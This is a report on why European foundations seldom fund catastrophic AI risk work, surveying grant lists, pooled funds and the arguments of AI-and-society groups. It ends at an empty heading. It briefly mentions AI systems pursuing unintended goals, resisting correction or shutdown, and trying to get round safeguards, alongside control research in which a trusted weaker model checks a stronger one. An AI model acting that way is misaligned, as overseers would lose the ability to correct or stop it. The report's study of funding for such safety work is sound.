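# Why European foundations and donors rarely fund work on catastrophic AI risk

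## European foundations and the two kinds of AI work they could fund

Philanthropic foundations are private bodies that hold and spend money for public purposes such as health, education, the arts and research, and some now also fund work on artificial intelligence. In Europe, most of this AI funding goes to work on how AI affects rights, jobs, democracy and market power. Little goes to work on catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a similar scale, through misuse, accident or systems pursuing goals of their own. Hardly any foundation has publicly refused to fund such work, so the evidence for a funding gap is indirect, and people who agree that the gap exists explain it differently.

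### What the money buys

Catastrophic-risk work means research, policy, testing and training of people aimed at reducing catastrophic AI risk. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The usual example of misuse is a model that helps someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a survey in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months of the survey, frontier models had some of those abilities. A separate worry is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

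Coefficient Giving, a US funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long been the largest donor to this work, and its grants are examples of what a donor can fund. In technical research, it has supported Redwood Research, a non-profit lab that designs safeguards meant to hold even when a model tries to get round them, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check a stronger one's output. In testing, it supported Percy Liang at Stanford University, whose group built Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that testers give to new models before release. In policy, the think tank RAND has used Coefficient Giving's money to study how companies could keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Coefficient Giving has also funded BlueDot Impact, whose online training courses had reached more than 4,500 people by October 2025.

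AI-and-society work covers research, advocacy and litigation on AI's effects on rights, discrimination, work, democracy, market power and the environment. *How to Fund Public Interest Work Around AI in Europe?*, a 2021 study from the Brussels-based European AI Fund (now the European AI & Society Fund), gives an early overview of the field. The campaigners and academics interviewed for it most often ranked investigation and strategic litigation as the top skills. Investigation means finding out where a police force, an employer or a welfare office uses AI, and how that affects people. Litigation has succeeded in the Netherlands, where civil-liberties groups sued over SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag likely welfare fraud, and a court in The Hague struck down its legal basis in 2020. Research in this field often tests whether a product does what its seller claims,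 and policy advocates try to shape EU law before industry does.

The two kinds of work overlap, most clearly in the EU's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, civil society groups criticised it, according to the European AI Fund, for vagueness, loopholes and missing limits on mass surveillance and discriminatory practices. The final version, adopted in 2024, added duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act's preamble lists help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of human control among these risks, alongside harmful bias and damage to democratic processes. A lawyer who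 presses the Commission to enforce these duties is therefore doing both kinds of work. A foundation can fund that lawyer without mentioning "catastrophic risk", which makes it harder to count who funds each kind.

### How a foundation decides

Philea, the association of European foundations, gives a working definition of a public-benefit foundation in *The Fabric of Giving 2025*: an independent non-profit body with its own board, no members or shareholders, and its own reliable income, which it spends on public purposes. The income usually comes from an endowment, capital that a founder sets aside and the foundation invests. Many endowments began as a family fortune. Some consist of company shares. For example, the Robert Bosch Stiftung owns most of the engineering group Bosch. It has provided more than €2.3 billion for philanthropic purposes since 1964, according to *Philanthropy in Europe*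 (Hoolwerf and Vamstad, 2026). Italy has its own type, the foundations of banking origin, which grew out of a reform of the country's savings banks in the 1990s and together hold about €40 billion.

Not all foundations make grants, which matters to groups seeking money. Grant-making foundations give their money mainly to other organisations, while operating foundations spend it mainly on projects run by their own staff. In Germany, 59.8% of foundations only make grants, 18.1% only run projects and 22.1% do both, according to Hoolwerf and Vamstad. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, one of the best-known German foundations, is an operating foundation, so an outside organisation cannot apply to it for a grant and would have to interest its staff in the subject instead.

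The founder's deed also fixes what a foundation may spend money on. In 2022, 46.1% of German foundations listed social services among their purposes, and 22.1% listed science and research. Only 4.3% listed democracy and civic engagement, and 2.2% listed civil protection and disaster relief. None of these headings mentions AI, but catastrophic-risk work could fit under science, or arguably under disaster relief, and AI-and-society work could fit under democracy.

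Within those purposes, a board typically approves a strategy for several years, and programme managers then look for organisations that fit it. Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, for example, started a five-year strategy in 2021 that included the traceability of algorithms and hate speech online. A subject that becomes urgent in the second year of such a plan may have to wait for the next plan. Some foundations publish open calls and others fund by invitation only. The European AI Fund used an open call for one of its first two rounds and invitations for the other, so organisations unknown to its staff could not apply to the invited round.

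Project grants pay for a defined piece of work, while core grants let an organisation cover its general running costs. The German Schöpflin Foundation told the fund's interviewer that it gave core grants of around €50,000 to €200,000 a year, for three to ten years. Such grants may be getting more common. Oestreich, a philanthropy specialist at Con·Sense, a spin-off of the University of Basel's centre for philanthropy studies, sees funders moving away from purely project-based giving towards longer and more flexible relationships.

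Foundations that lack the staff or confidence to enter a field alone can join a pooled fund, in which several donors combine their money and either decide on grants jointly or leave the decisions to a shared team. The Network of European Foundations (NEF), a Brussels body, hosts several such funds and describes them in its *State of Play* (2026). Civitates, which supports civil society, independent media and the oversight of technology companies, has 34 partner foundations, six full-time staff and a 2026 budget of about €6 million. It now asks each partner for at least €100,000 a year, though smaller contributions still make up 18% of its budget. The European AI & Society Fund works similarly, with 18 partners and €3.5 million. In 2021 several foundations ruled out joining any pooled fund on principle, some because they wanted to avoid compromises. Adessium and Limelight, both Dutch, saw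 an advantage in the fund's staff, whose knowledge could partly replace their own, and both have since joined.

A family office is a private firm that manages one wealthy family's investments and often its giving. A large donation from one may need the consent of only one or two people. The European AI Fund left wealthy individuals out of its 2021 interviews because their ambitions and procedures differed so much from those of established foundations. That was reasonable for a fund seeking institutional members, but it meant the interviews missed the group that provides much of Europe's funding for work on catastrophic risk.

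### How much money there is, and where

Philea counts 175,000 public-benefit foundations in 34 European countries, with assets of €516 billion and yearly spending of €76 billion. *European Philanthropy Amounts to at Least €104.5 Billion Annually* (2026), from the European Research Network on Philanthropy (ERNOP), reports that foundations gave €20.6 billion, based on data mostly from 2022. The two figures are compatible because, as Philea's *Beyond the myth of big philanthropy* (2026) explains, the larger one covers everything foundations spend, including the running costs of the hospitals and museums that some of them own, while the smaller one covers only grants paid out of endowments.

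The smaller figure better indicates how much money a new field could hope to draw on, but it is also uncertain. The German chapter in Hoolwerf and Vamstad estimates €7.35 billion by adding about €2.5 billion of investment income to €4.9 billion of capital that founders put into new foundations. That capital may produce grants for decades, but it was not itself granted to anyone that year. The chapter's summary table gives €6.4 billion instead.

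ERNOP names Germany and Switzerland as the countries with the most active foundation sectors. Germany had 27,082 foundations with legal capacity under civil law at the end of 2025, up from 9,754 in 2000, according to the Bundesverband Deutscher Stiftungen's *Entwicklung des Stiftungsbestands 2000-2025*. Switzerland, with about a tenth of Germany's population, has 13,782 foundations. Their assets total CHF 159.6 billion, according to CEPS and SwissFoundations' *Schweizer Stiftungsvermögen steigt auf knapp CHF 160 Milliarden* (2026). But foundation counts can be misleading. Poland has about 21,000 active foundations, and the vast majority have no endowment and exist to collect money from others, often from local government.

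The 2021 study for the European AI Fund traced such differences to what people in each country expect of the state. The French had long seen the public good as the government's job, private philanthropy was politically unpopular there, and little money for work on AI and society came from outside government and industry. Italy's philanthropic sector was older than Germany's and about as large, but its foundations mostly filled gaps in public welfare. They therefore funded equal access to digital tools more than scrutiny of the tools' effects.

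That picture of France seems inconsistent with the €16 billion that French foundations spent in 2022. The 2021 breakdown in Hoolwerf and Vamstad explains most of the discrepancy. Social services accounted for 39.6% of the spending and health for 32.5%, and many French foundations run hospitals, retirement homes or museums themselves. France may be a weaker source of grants than its total suggests, but how much weaker is unknown. The same chapter gives no figure for grants from endowments, because French accounts do not separate that income from donations.

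Technology was a small part of most budgets. The European foundations that spoke to the fund in 2021 typically spent €1 million to €3 million a year on it, spread over many grantees, while their US counterparts spent $3 million to $14 million.

### The few funders of catastrophic-risk work

Work on catastrophic AI risk has few main funders worldwide. Coefficient Giving directs money chiefly from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and also advises more than 20 other individual donors who give significant sums to the field. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund run their own funds and advise donors independently. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, is a large individual donor, and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, also makes grants. Many of the donors come from effective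 altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy totalled roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for the whole field.

The estimate comes from people appealing for more donors, who have a reason to stress scarcity, and it compares figures from two different years. The concentration of funding is harder to dispute, because the organisation reporting it dominates the field. It also says European money would be particularly useful, because in policy work the source of a grant affects how others see the recipient, so a group working on European policy gains from having recognisably European funders. Many grantees also want no single donor to supply more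 than half of their income, so a dollar from a new donor can allow them to accept roughly one more from Good Ventures.

### How to tell that a gap exists

National statistics on giving cannot show the gap. Hoolwerf and Vamstad sort donations into nine broad categories, from religion to education and research, and none of them is technology. Philea notes that many foundations do not have to publish accounts. Germany's national register, which Philea expects from 2028, will record foundations' names, seats and governance structures, but not their grants. Grant data is better in Britain, where funders can publish their grants in a common format and a public website called GrantNav makes them searchable.

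Philea (2026) mapped European foundations' environmental funding grant by grant. It found that the same 108 foundations gave €1.3 billion in environmental grants of €25,000 or more in 2021 and €1.9 billion in 2024. There is no similar count for AI, so anyone who wants to know what AI work European foundations leave out has to piece it together from published grant lists, strategy papers and interviews with staff.

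Grant lists, strategy papers and interviews can each mislead. A grant list names an organisation and a programme, but none of the European foundations that the European AI Fund interviewed in 2021 had "AI" in a programme title. The Sigrid Rausing Trust supported some groups that worked on AI, but it did so through core funding under its human rights programme, so the AI work does not appear as a separate sum. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had a programme called "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Strategy papers record what a board intends, which may differ from what it later approves. Interviews can reveal reasons that no document contains, but the 2021 round covered only ten European foundations, three of which mostly received grants instead of making them. Above all, a lack of catastrophic-risk grants is ambiguous, because a foundation may have considered the subject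 and turned it down, or may never have received a proposal.

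## What European foundations pay for under the heading of AI

Published grant lists are incomplete, but they show where some of Europe's best-known foundations put their AI money. Much of it goes to groups that scrutinise companies and governments, research on elections and online platforms, and university projects on AI ethics. Some of it helps schools, hospitals and public offices use AI. Grants whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic AI risk are hard to find, though a few fund closely related work.

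The published amounts cannot be added up to get a European total, because they overlap. When the Robert Bosch Stiftung pays into the European AI & Society Fund, the same money appears in both the foundation's spending and the fund's grants. The figures also cover different periods, with some covering a single year and others covering grants that run for four or five years.

### The pooled fund in Brussels

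The European AI & Society Fund began in 2020 as the European AI Fund. Its first open call distributed €1.55 million among 16 organisations, according to the King Baudouin Foundation, one of its Belgian backers. *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, an announcement by the fund, reports that it has since awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries, with money from 20 funders. The pace has picked up, with €3.5 million in new grants in 2024 alone, according to the fund's *Our impact in 2024*. The €10 million in pledges, announced later, came in within 18 months.

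Individual grants are small. In 2024 the fund renewed its support for 18 organisations with €1.89 million, an average of €105,000 each for a year and a half (*Launching our new Build & Breakthrough initiatives to meet the AI challenge*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, received €59,032 of this (*Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society*, 2024). In a later round the fund assessed 24 of its grantees, renewed 14 and ended its support for the rest. The Dutch group Algorithm Audit received €179,400 in that round to build and test a way of evaluating large language models and chatbots in government services (*€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*).

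Testing language models is also a large part of catastrophic-risk work, and some of the skills are the same. But Algorithm Audit is building its framework for public offices that use a chatbot to deal with citizens, whereas Stanford's Cybench tasks measure how well a model can hack. A funder could support either without learning much about the other.

The fund credits its grantees with helping to win legal protection against discrimination, social scoring and biometric surveillance, with slowing the construction of data centres, and with obtaining new safety measures for children whose chatbots encourage self-harm. The danger from these chatbots, like that from loss of control, comes from the model's own behaviour, but the victims are individual users. According to its *Annual report 2025*, the fund supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows that year, and more than half of the organisations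 work on social or environmental justice.

The European AI & Society Fund announced four programmes in 2024 that could in principle have covered catastrophic risk. They fund the enforcement of European AI law, work on global governance, new policy ideas and new ways of talking about AI. People who worry about catastrophic risk also want international rules, for instance on how companies develop the most capable systems. However, the fund described its global governance programme as a way to make human rights central to such rules and to help civil society groups act together, and the description does not mention frontier AI or loss of control. It is unclear whether any grantee has nonetheless used the money for work on frontier models. The same is true of the enforcement programme, since a group could use such a grant to press for enforcement of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models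 with systemic risk.

According to the fund's *Strategy 2026-2030*, the problem is that a few technology companies decide the direction of AI and grow richer and more powerful by doing so. The fund plans to respond by making grants to technology and social justice groups, bringing in more money for the field from donors without corporate ties, and helping funders and campaigners work more closely together. For its more targeted grants, it wants to explore climate, labour and what it calls the social fabric. None of these areas covers engineered pathogens or models that resist shutdown, so a proposal on either would have to fit the strategy's general language on corporate power.

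The fund's newest programme, a €2 million call named *Building Narrative Power* that opened in July 2026, is narrower still. It is for organisations that want to develop and test public messages about AI. Applicants had to choose among the themes of data centres, jobs and young people, which the fund picked because opinion research suggested that the public cares about them most. A group that wanted to test messages about catastrophic risk therefore had no theme to apply under. The call does not define AI technically, so it does not exclude frontier models as such. The fund expects to support at most 15 projects with up to €150,000 each and will announce its decisions on 14 December 2026.

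The fund's previous call drew 325 applications for 15 places, so fewer than 5% succeeded. AI-and-society groups in Europe are therefore short of money too, and a foundation that moved funds from them to catastrophic-risk work would leave less for a field where most applicants are already rejected.

The fund's American donors include the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. Ford approved $450,000 in core support for three years (Ford Foundation, 2025). In the fund's announcement, a Hewlett representative said that membership had helped the foundation work out where Europe belongs in its growing AI programme. The announcement does not break down the €10 million by donor, so the American share is unknown. The fund is also finding new European donors, such as the Dutch Postcode Lottery,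 which is giving €1 million.

### Stiftung Mercator's digital grants

The Schmidt family, merchants from Duisburg, established Stiftung Mercator in 1996. Its four subjects are digital society, climate, participation and social cohesion, and Europe's role in the world. In 2025 it approved about €61.3 million for 80 new projects, according to its annual report. The foundation's audited accounts, in Dr. Wassermann Audit's *Bestätigungsvermerk*, give the same total but list 82 projects.

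Mercator publishes an alphabetical list of its grants, with the amount and a short description of each. The first ten entries for 2024 and the first ten for 2025 include ten grants on digital subjects, worth €4.47 million in total.

| Subject | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny of AI and AI policy | AlgorithmWatch; Network of European Foundations | €1,900,000 |
| Elections and online information | Democracy Reporting International; Institute for Strategic Dialogue | €1,257,000 |
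| Market power of large technology companies | Finanzwende Recherche (two grants); Rebalance Now | €603,300 |
| How the state buys technology | Bundesverband Materialwirtschaft, Einkauf und Logistik | €598,500 |
| Young people's part in digital policy | Gesellschaft für Informatik | €100,000 |
| AI-generated data in social research | Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft | €10,000 |

None of these grants is for work on catastrophic risk. But the sample is small, at 20 of 188 entries, and alphabetical rather than random. It includes any project whose title begins with "AI" and misses those that begin with "KI", the German abbreviation. A grant on frontier models could be further down the list.

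The largest of the ten grants, €1.65 million, goes to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. Stiftung Mercator is providing it as core funding from July 2026 to June 2030, about €410,000 a year, so that the group can reorganise around a revised theory of how it brings about change. AlgorithmWatch could spend some of the money on frontier AI without this appearing in the grant list, so the label "AI-and-society" describes the recipient and its record more reliably than it describes all the spending.

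Stiftung Mercator is giving Democracy Reporting International €1 million over three years to study the online information environment, particularly around European elections. Mercator hopes the results will help put the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act into practice. The grant's connection to the AI Act is therefore through elections, not the Act's rules on frontier models. An earlier grant of €257,000 to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Mercator lists for 2024, has "systemic risks" in its title, but these are false and misleading videos and audio on social media before German elections.

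Several of the 2025 grants continue earlier work. The projects of AlgorithmWatch, Democracy Reporting International and the Gesellschaft für Informatik have "II" in their titles, and Finanzwende Recherche, which studies the move of large technology companies into banking and payments, received €173,300 in 2024 and €330,000 a year later. A new subject might enter the portfolio in the same way. A frontier-AI group would probably start with a grant about the size of Finanzwende Recherche's first, and would need someone at the foundation to support it until it received a larger one.

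Judging by the sample, digital work is also a modest part of Mercator's budget. The foundation approved €7 million for a network that promotes knowledge of China in German schools, nearly twice the combined total of the six digital grants from 2025 in the sample.

Mercator made an older and larger grant to academic research in 2022, giving €3.8 million to the universities of Bonn and Cambridge for a five-year project called Desirable Digitalisation (University of Bonn, *Stiftung Mercator awards €3.8 Million to the Universities of Bonn and Cambridge*, 2022). The Cambridge partner was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A core team of 17 researchers set out to examine how different cultures think about AI, human nature and fundamental rights, and how past injustices shape present technology. They also planned to work with companies on principles for designing just and sustainable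 AI. The applicants and the foundation were willing to ask large questions about where AI is heading, but the announcement doesn't mention systems that escape control or help to kill on a large scale.

In October 2025 Mercator, the Joachim Herz Stiftung and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Demokratie jointly granted €4 million to the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. According to HIIG (2025), the institute will use the money to reorganise its research around democratic change, new technologies and the future of law, and entrepreneurship, alongside an existing focus on AI and society. This is again institutional funding, so the institute's researchers will have some freedom to choose what they study.

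Mercator revised its strategy for the five years from 2026. Stiftung Mercator says its digital team now supports the modernisation of the state and efforts to curb platform business models that undermine democracy, and wants to connect digital policy with other fields. The last aim could include a project on AI and biosecurity, for example, while the other two match the subjects in the table. According to its accounts, Mercator also expects to expand its grant-making in 2026. In the management report, it expects its existing themes, including democratic principles in the digital sphere, to become more important. More money alone would therefore not bring catastrophic risk into the programme, and the next full revision of the strategy may be years away.

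Stiftung Mercator's staff follow the debate about frontier AI. In August 2026 the foundation held an online discussion with Philip Fox, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, a scenario about a future dominated by frontier AI, and Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Europe. The head of Mercator's digital team chaired it. The invitation covered investment, computing power, energy use, workers' rights, dependence on American cloud companies and what a distinctly European strategy might look like. The event was a discussion rather than a grant, and it was mainly about competitiveness and power, but it makes ignorance of frontier AI an unlikely explanation for Mercator's choices.

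Mercator founds its own organisations on subjects it considers strategically important, so it does not depend on finding suitable applicants. Its accounts show that it held shares in nine companies at the end of 2025, including the China institute MERICS and Agora Digitale Transformation, which works on the digital state. None of the nine specialises in AI safety. Mercator has built up expertise on China and climate policy over many years by founding organisations, so it would know how to overcome a shortage of German groups working on catastrophic risk.

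### Bosch and Bertelsmann

The Robert Bosch Stiftung made AI its main theme for 2026, but how much it will spend on it is unclear. The summary of its February press release, *Between Opportunities and Risks* (2026), gives a figure of around €17 million for the use of digital technologies such as AI for the common good, while the main text gives €8 million for what appears to be the same purpose. The €17 million is the likelier total, because an article on the foundation's website, *AI in the Service of the Common Good* (2026), repeats it. The €8 million may be a part of that total, perhaps the money for new initiatives, or a mistake. The foundation spent about €195 million in 2025, so the two figures equal roughly 9% and 4% of a year's spending.

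Most of Bosch's examples involve helping people use AI. Its health campus in Stuttgart has a showroom, meant to reduce visitors' reservations, where they can try digital health products. The foundation and Stanford University train educators, who then teach schoolteachers to use AI in class. Its health work also includes a chatbot, Sundi, that explains medical matters to the public. Bosch also belongs to the European AI & Society Fund, whose grantees often campaign against particular uses of AI, so a single budget line for "AI" can cover both promotion and criticism of the technology.

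The foundation's managers know that some people in the industry expect much greater upheaval. They wrote in the website article that prominent technology figures had recently warned of profound disruption, and that these developments deserved the foundation's full attention, though not out of alarmism. They then turned to fair participation, better public services and new forms of learning. The article paraphrases the warnings as being about jobs and social change, but it doesn't show whether the managers understood them that way or considered catastrophic scenarios and set them aside.

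The Bertelsmann Stiftung is an operating foundation, so it makes almost no outside grants. It did pay €13.5 million to affiliated non-profit bodies in 2025, including €3 million to the Founders Foundation, which supports start-ups, and €2.3 million to its North American sister foundation. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it also commissions studies, such as one from Fulda University of Applied Sciences on the qualifications of childcare workers. An outside researcher on AI risk could at most hope for a commission of this kind.

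The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Review of our work in 2025* puts total spending at €76.2 million and spending on the programme "Digitalization and the Common Good" at €1.79 million, down from €1.93 million the year before. That is 2.3% of the total, the smallest share of any programme. Education received €8.9 million. Bertelsmann still has some influence over the German debate on AI, because its staff publish a great deal and take their findings to ministries.

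Its AI work began in 2017 with a project called Ethics of Algorithms. The successor, *reframe[Tech]*, is based on the view that ethical discussion is no longer enough and that principles need to be backed by concrete, binding rules. The staff advise lawmakers on AI regulation, help public employees judge AI systems, and support charities and social services that use them. In 2025 they worked on how Germany should apply the AI Act, on publicly owned alternatives to commercial models, and on the large computing centres that the EU calls AI gigafactories. Their EuroStack study, on how Europe could depend less on foreign cloud companies, was taken up in the German government's coalition agreement. Recent titles in the foundation's *Project News* are on similar subjects and include studies of interoperability, decentralised social media and simpler AI rules.

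One of these publications, *Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025), is about the general-purpose foundation models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Safety researchers test these models, or close relatives of them, for help with weapons. Bertelsmann's summary of the report lists other dangers: haphazard training data, opaque processes, profit-driven business models, and harm to vulnerable groups. The 40-page report is for organisations with a social mission, and the question for them is whether to rely on such models at all and what they could use instead.

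Bertelsmann's annual report also mentions work on the "systemic risks" of generative models. The AI Act uses the same phrase, but there it includes loss of control. This example and the Mercator grant on election videos show why keyword searches of grant lists can mislead. Counting every project on "systemic risk" or "AI safety" would overestimate how much European foundations spend on catastrophic risk, while searching only for "catastrophic risk" would miss core grants and policy work that might help reduce it.

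Bertelsmann already works on severe threats. Its Europe programme started a project on resilience and security in 2025 that covers defence, civil protection and digital infrastructure. Bertelsmann and its North American sister foundation drew up scenarios for global disorder in 2035 and used a crowdsourced forecasting platform to estimate developments in transatlantic relations. Another project, on young people and democracy, is beginning to look at how today's policy can take account of future generations. Catastrophic AI risk could fit into any of these without a new programme. So far the foundation has kept AI mainly in its digital team, which focuses on regulation, public infrastructure and corporate power. The team's current project, *Digitalization and the Common Good*, has aims that include AI models that are transparent, controllable and suited to the needs of government and the public-interest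 sector. Researchers who study loss of control also want controllable systems, meaning ones that people can still correct, but the project description does not define the word.

### Science foundations

The Volkswagen Foundation, a research funder independent of the carmaker, awarded €35.9 million through its programme on AI and society between 2017 and 2025, according to the foundation's *AI & Society*. The money supported 48 planning grants and workshops and 21 multi-year projects. The total is more than two and a half times what the European AI & Society Fund has awarded since 2020. Each multi-year project had to combine technical researchers with social scientists or humanities scholars.

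The Volkswagen Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that seven consortia shared €9.8 million in one round for work on medical diagnosis, remote therapy, financial forecasting, scientific images and journalism. Other teams studied automated decisions in the courts, AI in elderly care, an anonymous treatment service meant to prevent child abuse, and a digital companion that helps young people recognise false news. The projects were about particular systems in settings such as a clinic or a courtroom. Such systems were the obvious thing to study when the programme began.

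The programme's last application deadline was at the end of 2020, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. In the interview that marked the programme's end, the staff said that its central themes were as pressing as ever, but that many detailed results were out of date by the time the researchers presented them because the software had changed. They added that nobody in 2018 could have foreseen the social impact of the new chatbots. The absence of frontier AI from the programme is therefore weak evidence about the foundation's present views. The foundation's decision not to open a successor when the models improved is stronger evidence. Its staff considered one unnecessary because many of its other programmes by then included AI and other funders had become active. They also reported criticism from the field that the programme was too short, and that lasting research structures would have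 needed longer funding.

The foundation still funds AI research in its home state, Lower Saxony. Together with the state government, it offers postdoctoral researchers up to €2 million over five years to start their own AI groups. The call covered new methods and their application to existing data. An applicant might have proposed research on making models more reliable or easier to inspect, which also matters for catastrophic risk, but the call did not single it out.

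The Daimler und Benz Stiftung made a smaller research grant in 2024, committing about €1.5 million over three years to a group under Jens Gerken at TU Dortmund. According to the foundation's *Künstliche Intelligenz für mehr Demokratie* (2024), the researchers are developing AI methods that help citizens form opinions and take part in politics. Like much of Bosch's programme, the project is based on the idea that AI can do good if people design it well.

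Support for an institute can be harder to classify than support for a project. The Hector foundation in Germany backs the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a centre for fundamental AI research that also employs safety researchers. A UK government grant pays for those researchers, so the foundation supports their work only indirectly, by helping to fund the institute. In Sweden, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation finances AI research on a national scale, but it is unclear how much of that research, if any, concerns the safety of frontier models. It is also unclear how much such work, if any, is funded by the Leverhulme Trust in Britain or by Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, which is interested in algorithms and online hate speech but may also make other grants.

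### Grants on the border of catastrophic-risk work

The Berlin technology policy think tank interface, formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, works on AI, semiconductors and cybersecurity. It is well placed to receive money from a German foundation that wants policy advice on frontier AI. Its *Financial Transparency* for 2024 lists about €1.99 million from individual foundations. Roughly two thirds of that is from Hewlett, Luminate, Coefficient Giving and Open Society, all of which draw on American fortunes, while less than 30% is from German bodies.

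Only one of the lines is labelled "AI governance", a €32,000 grant from the Carl Zeiss Stiftung, a German foundation that mainly supports science. The grant makes up 1.6% of the listed sum. It is the closest to an exception among the established German foundations, but the label alone does not show whether the work concerns catastrophic risk, because AI governance can mean rules for models that might help to build weapons or rules for software that sorts job applications.

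In its accounts, interface reports a total income from foundations of €1.35 million, about €640,000 less than the individual entries add up to. The entries may include money for later years or sums that interface passed on to partners, but this is a guess. The shares therefore show only roughly who supported interface in 2024, and they cover one organisation in one year. Even allowing for large errors, German foundations provided a minority of the support for a leading German think tank in this field, and they gave very little for AI governance.

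Open Philanthropy, a donor concerned with catastrophic risk that is now called Coefficient Giving, had earlier recommended a grant of €390,528 to the same organisation for similar work. The grant was for reports on where AI specialists move and on the worldwide supply chain for microchips. Open Philanthropy classified it under potential risks from advanced AI, though a European foundation might have classified it under industrial policy or digital sovereignty. The supply chain matters to those risks because frontier models require large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Knowledge of it helps governments to see who could train a dangerous system and perhaps to intervene.

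Some of the work Mercator and Bertelsmann fund, such as expertise on the AI Act or on Europe's computing infrastructure, could help governments manage catastrophic risk, although neither foundation presents it in those terms. This would narrow the gap only partly, because a donor concerned with catastrophic risk would ask different questions about the same subjects. Bertelsmann's staff, for instance, asked whether Europe's planned computing centres, or gigafactories, match demand and serve the public. A grant for catastrophic-risk work might fund research on who may train which models there, what tests they must pass first and how operators would notice a theft of the weights.

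Foundations with broad programmes can pay for such work directly. The AI Safety Fund, which grew out of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, gives grants to independent researchers who study the most serious risks of the newest general-purpose models. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists the McGovern and Packard foundations and Schmidt Sciences, all American, among the fund's philanthropic backers. Packard is a traditional family foundation, better known for supporting ocean conservation than for any interest in frontier AI. A European foundation without technical staff could also have joined the fund and left the choice of projects to specialists, although it might have hesitated because of the fund's close links to industry. The only European named in the announcement is Jaan Tallinn, who gives as an individual. On the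 continent, too, technology founders and the organisations they set up, such as Norrsken in Sweden, fund this work more readily than the older foundations do.

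## The case for putting present harms and corporate power first

No large European foundation appears to have published an argument for leaving catastrophic risk to others. The arguments come mostly from organisations close to the foundations, such as the European AI & Society Fund and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that receives core funding from Stiftung Mercator. The digital staff of the Bertelsmann Stiftung come closest to speaking for a foundation. A foundation may fund a group without sharing its opinions, so these arguments are only indirect evidence of what persuaded any board.

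Their combined case is that AI already harms identifiable people, and few organisations speak for them. A handful of companies decide how the technology develops and strongly influence public debate about it. Foundations are one of the few sources of money independent of those companies, so they should fund work to counter the companies' influence. On this view, talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields, benefits the companies, so foundations should be wary of adding to it.

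### From present harms to a counterweight

The harms are the best-documented part of the case. In a strategy update from about 2024, the Bertelsmann Stiftung lists everyday discrimination by AI systems, environmental pollution and poor working conditions in the global south. AlgorithmWatch has investigated the conditions of workers who train AI and the spread of data centres into European communities. It also studied chatbots around regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that their safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates. This kind of work suits a foundation well because victims can testify and a court can order a remedy, as one did in the Dutch SyRI case. The board can also see within a few years whether a grant achieved anything, which is harder in catastrophic-risk work because success often means that an event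 does not happen.

The groups that do this work are few and poor. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) surveyed the organisations the fund supported, about 30 at the time. Many expected to cut back their AI work sharply or stop it if the fund did not renew their grants. Two thirds also received money from at least one of the foundations behind the fund, so a change of strategy at one foundation could hurt many groups at once. Some could offer their staff only short contracts. EU programmes were a poor substitute, because the paperwork was heavy and research institutes usually won the larger grants. Only one group reported taking corporate donations.

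The Bertelsmann team expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $200 billion in AI in 2024, more than the yearly economic output of each of 139 countries. That is about nine times what all European foundations give to all causes in a year, by ERNOP's count. Foundations cannot match this spending, so they have to counter the companies' power through laws, courts and public opinion, where small sums can have large effects.

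Studies of the press provide some of the evidence that companies also steer the debate. Before ChatGPT was released, researchers examined eight months of reporting in six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that a third of the sources in the coverage analysed came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, and that researchers in Canada also found technology news mostly optimistic. More recent research by Rootcause, which the fund supported, reached a similar conclusion about who dominates the coverage.

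These studies support the claim that companies are prominent in the debate about AI, but they mostly found enthusiasm. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate*, from mid-2026, lists the beliefs that most obstruct its grantees: that regulation stifles innovation, that AI is inevitable progress and that it can "solve" national security. It does not list fear of extinction. The Bertelsmann team, however, writes that companies largely shape a debate that runs from utopian fantasies to dystopian horror, and blames them for both extremes.

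Nothing in the argument so far counts against catastrophic-risk work. An independent laboratory that tests whether a company's model can help make a pathogen also acts as a check on that company's power. Only the last step, the claim that warnings about superintelligence help the companies, is an objection to such work.

### AlgorithmWatch on AGI

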